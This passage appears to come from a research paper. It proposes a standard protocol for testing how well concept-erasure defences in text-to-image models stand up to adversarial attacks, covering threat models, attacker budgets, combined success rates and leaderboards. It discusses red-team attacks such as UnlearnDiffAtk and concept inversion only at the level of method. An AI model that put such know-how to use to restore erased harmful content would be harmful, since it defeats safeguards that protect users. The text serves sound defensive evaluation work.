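The following protocol combines the strongest parts of current practice. The numbers are suggestions.

1. Fix three threat models before testing. In the first, a user sends text to a hosted service and can't choose the seed. In the second, an auditor has the weights but may change only the prompt. In the third, someone has downloaded the model and may also change embeddings, latents and weights. A defence that a user can switch off or replace gets no credit in the third.

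2. Use the same prompts and seeds for every defence. Some prompts should name the concept and others only describe it. Keep one set for tuning and another, of about 400 prompts, for the final test. At a success rate of 20%, 400 prompts give an uncertainty of about four percentage points either way, compared with nearly seven for 142.

3. Choose one detector and threshold for each concept in advance. Check them against human labels on images from erased models, and save the raw scores so that others can apply a different threshold.

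4. Give every defence, old or new, the same number of tuning trials on the tuning prompts. Compare the resulting models at similar levels of utility.

5. Give the attacker the same computing time per prompt on the same graphics card for every defence, including restarts and failed searches. Report success rates at several points up to that limit. Reserve part of the time for an adaptive attack, preferably designed by someone who did not develop the defence.

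6. Within each threat model, count a prompt as broken if any of the attacks works on it. The rates for separate attacks can't replace this count. Two attacks that each succeed on 30% of prompts could together break anywhere from 30% to 60%. Confirm each success with new seeds, because a long search will also find lucky images and detector errors.

7. Report the combined rate with its interval, next to the rates for plain prompts and for the undefended model under the same attacks. Add utility results for everyday captions, closely related concepts and harmless concepts that often appear with the target. Attacks that supply a picture or a learned embedding also need a control model that never learned the concept.

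8. Release the erased checkpoints, the attack code and the outcome for every prompt. Other researchers can then run a new attack on old defences without having to recreate them.

The main obstacle is computing time. At 26 to 39 minutes per prompt, UnlearnDiffAtk alone would take about 170 to 260 hours to attack a single defence on 400 prompts. Training AdvUnlearn takes about 22 hours, judging by the time per iteration that Zhang and colleagues report. Few teams could run such a test on ten baselines for every paper. It would be more practical for one group to run the full protocol on released checkpoints and for teams proposing new defences to add results for only their own model.

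### One ranking or several

A common ranking would give researchers a reason to follow such a protocol. They could no longer choose the attacks, prompts and threshold that suit their own defence, and they would not need to copy figures from other papers. When a stronger attack appeared, the organisers could run it on every checkpoint and update all the scores together. A developer with little time could also use the ranking to decide which defences to consider first. RobustBench did much of this for image classifiers.

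Defences were easier to compare for image classifiers. Researchers could agree on a limit for pixel changes small enough that the photo's correct label stayed the same. Attackers of concept-erased models can write any prompt and may control much more than the prompt, and every result depends on a detector for the erased concept.

The ranking of the defences also changes with the attack and the concept. In the CASE comparison of eight defences, the rankings under UnlearnDiffAtk and concept inversion have a correlation of only about 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, concept inversion's success rate against AGE was the third lowest when the target was nudity, at 27.3%, but the highest when it was tench, at 99.4%, slightly above the rate for the undefended model.

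A single ranking would need fixed weights for all these results and for image quality. A hosted service and a company releasing its model parameters would reasonably choose different weights. Defence designers would also optimise for whichever attacks the organisers used, so a fixed set would gradually become a weaker test.

The better option is a shared test with a separate ranking for each threat model and kind of concept. Each ranking should show robustness and utility in separate columns, leave defences tied when the data can't separate them, and change when someone submits a successful adaptive attack. This keeps most of the benefits of a common ranking and lets a developer look up the case that matches the planned release.
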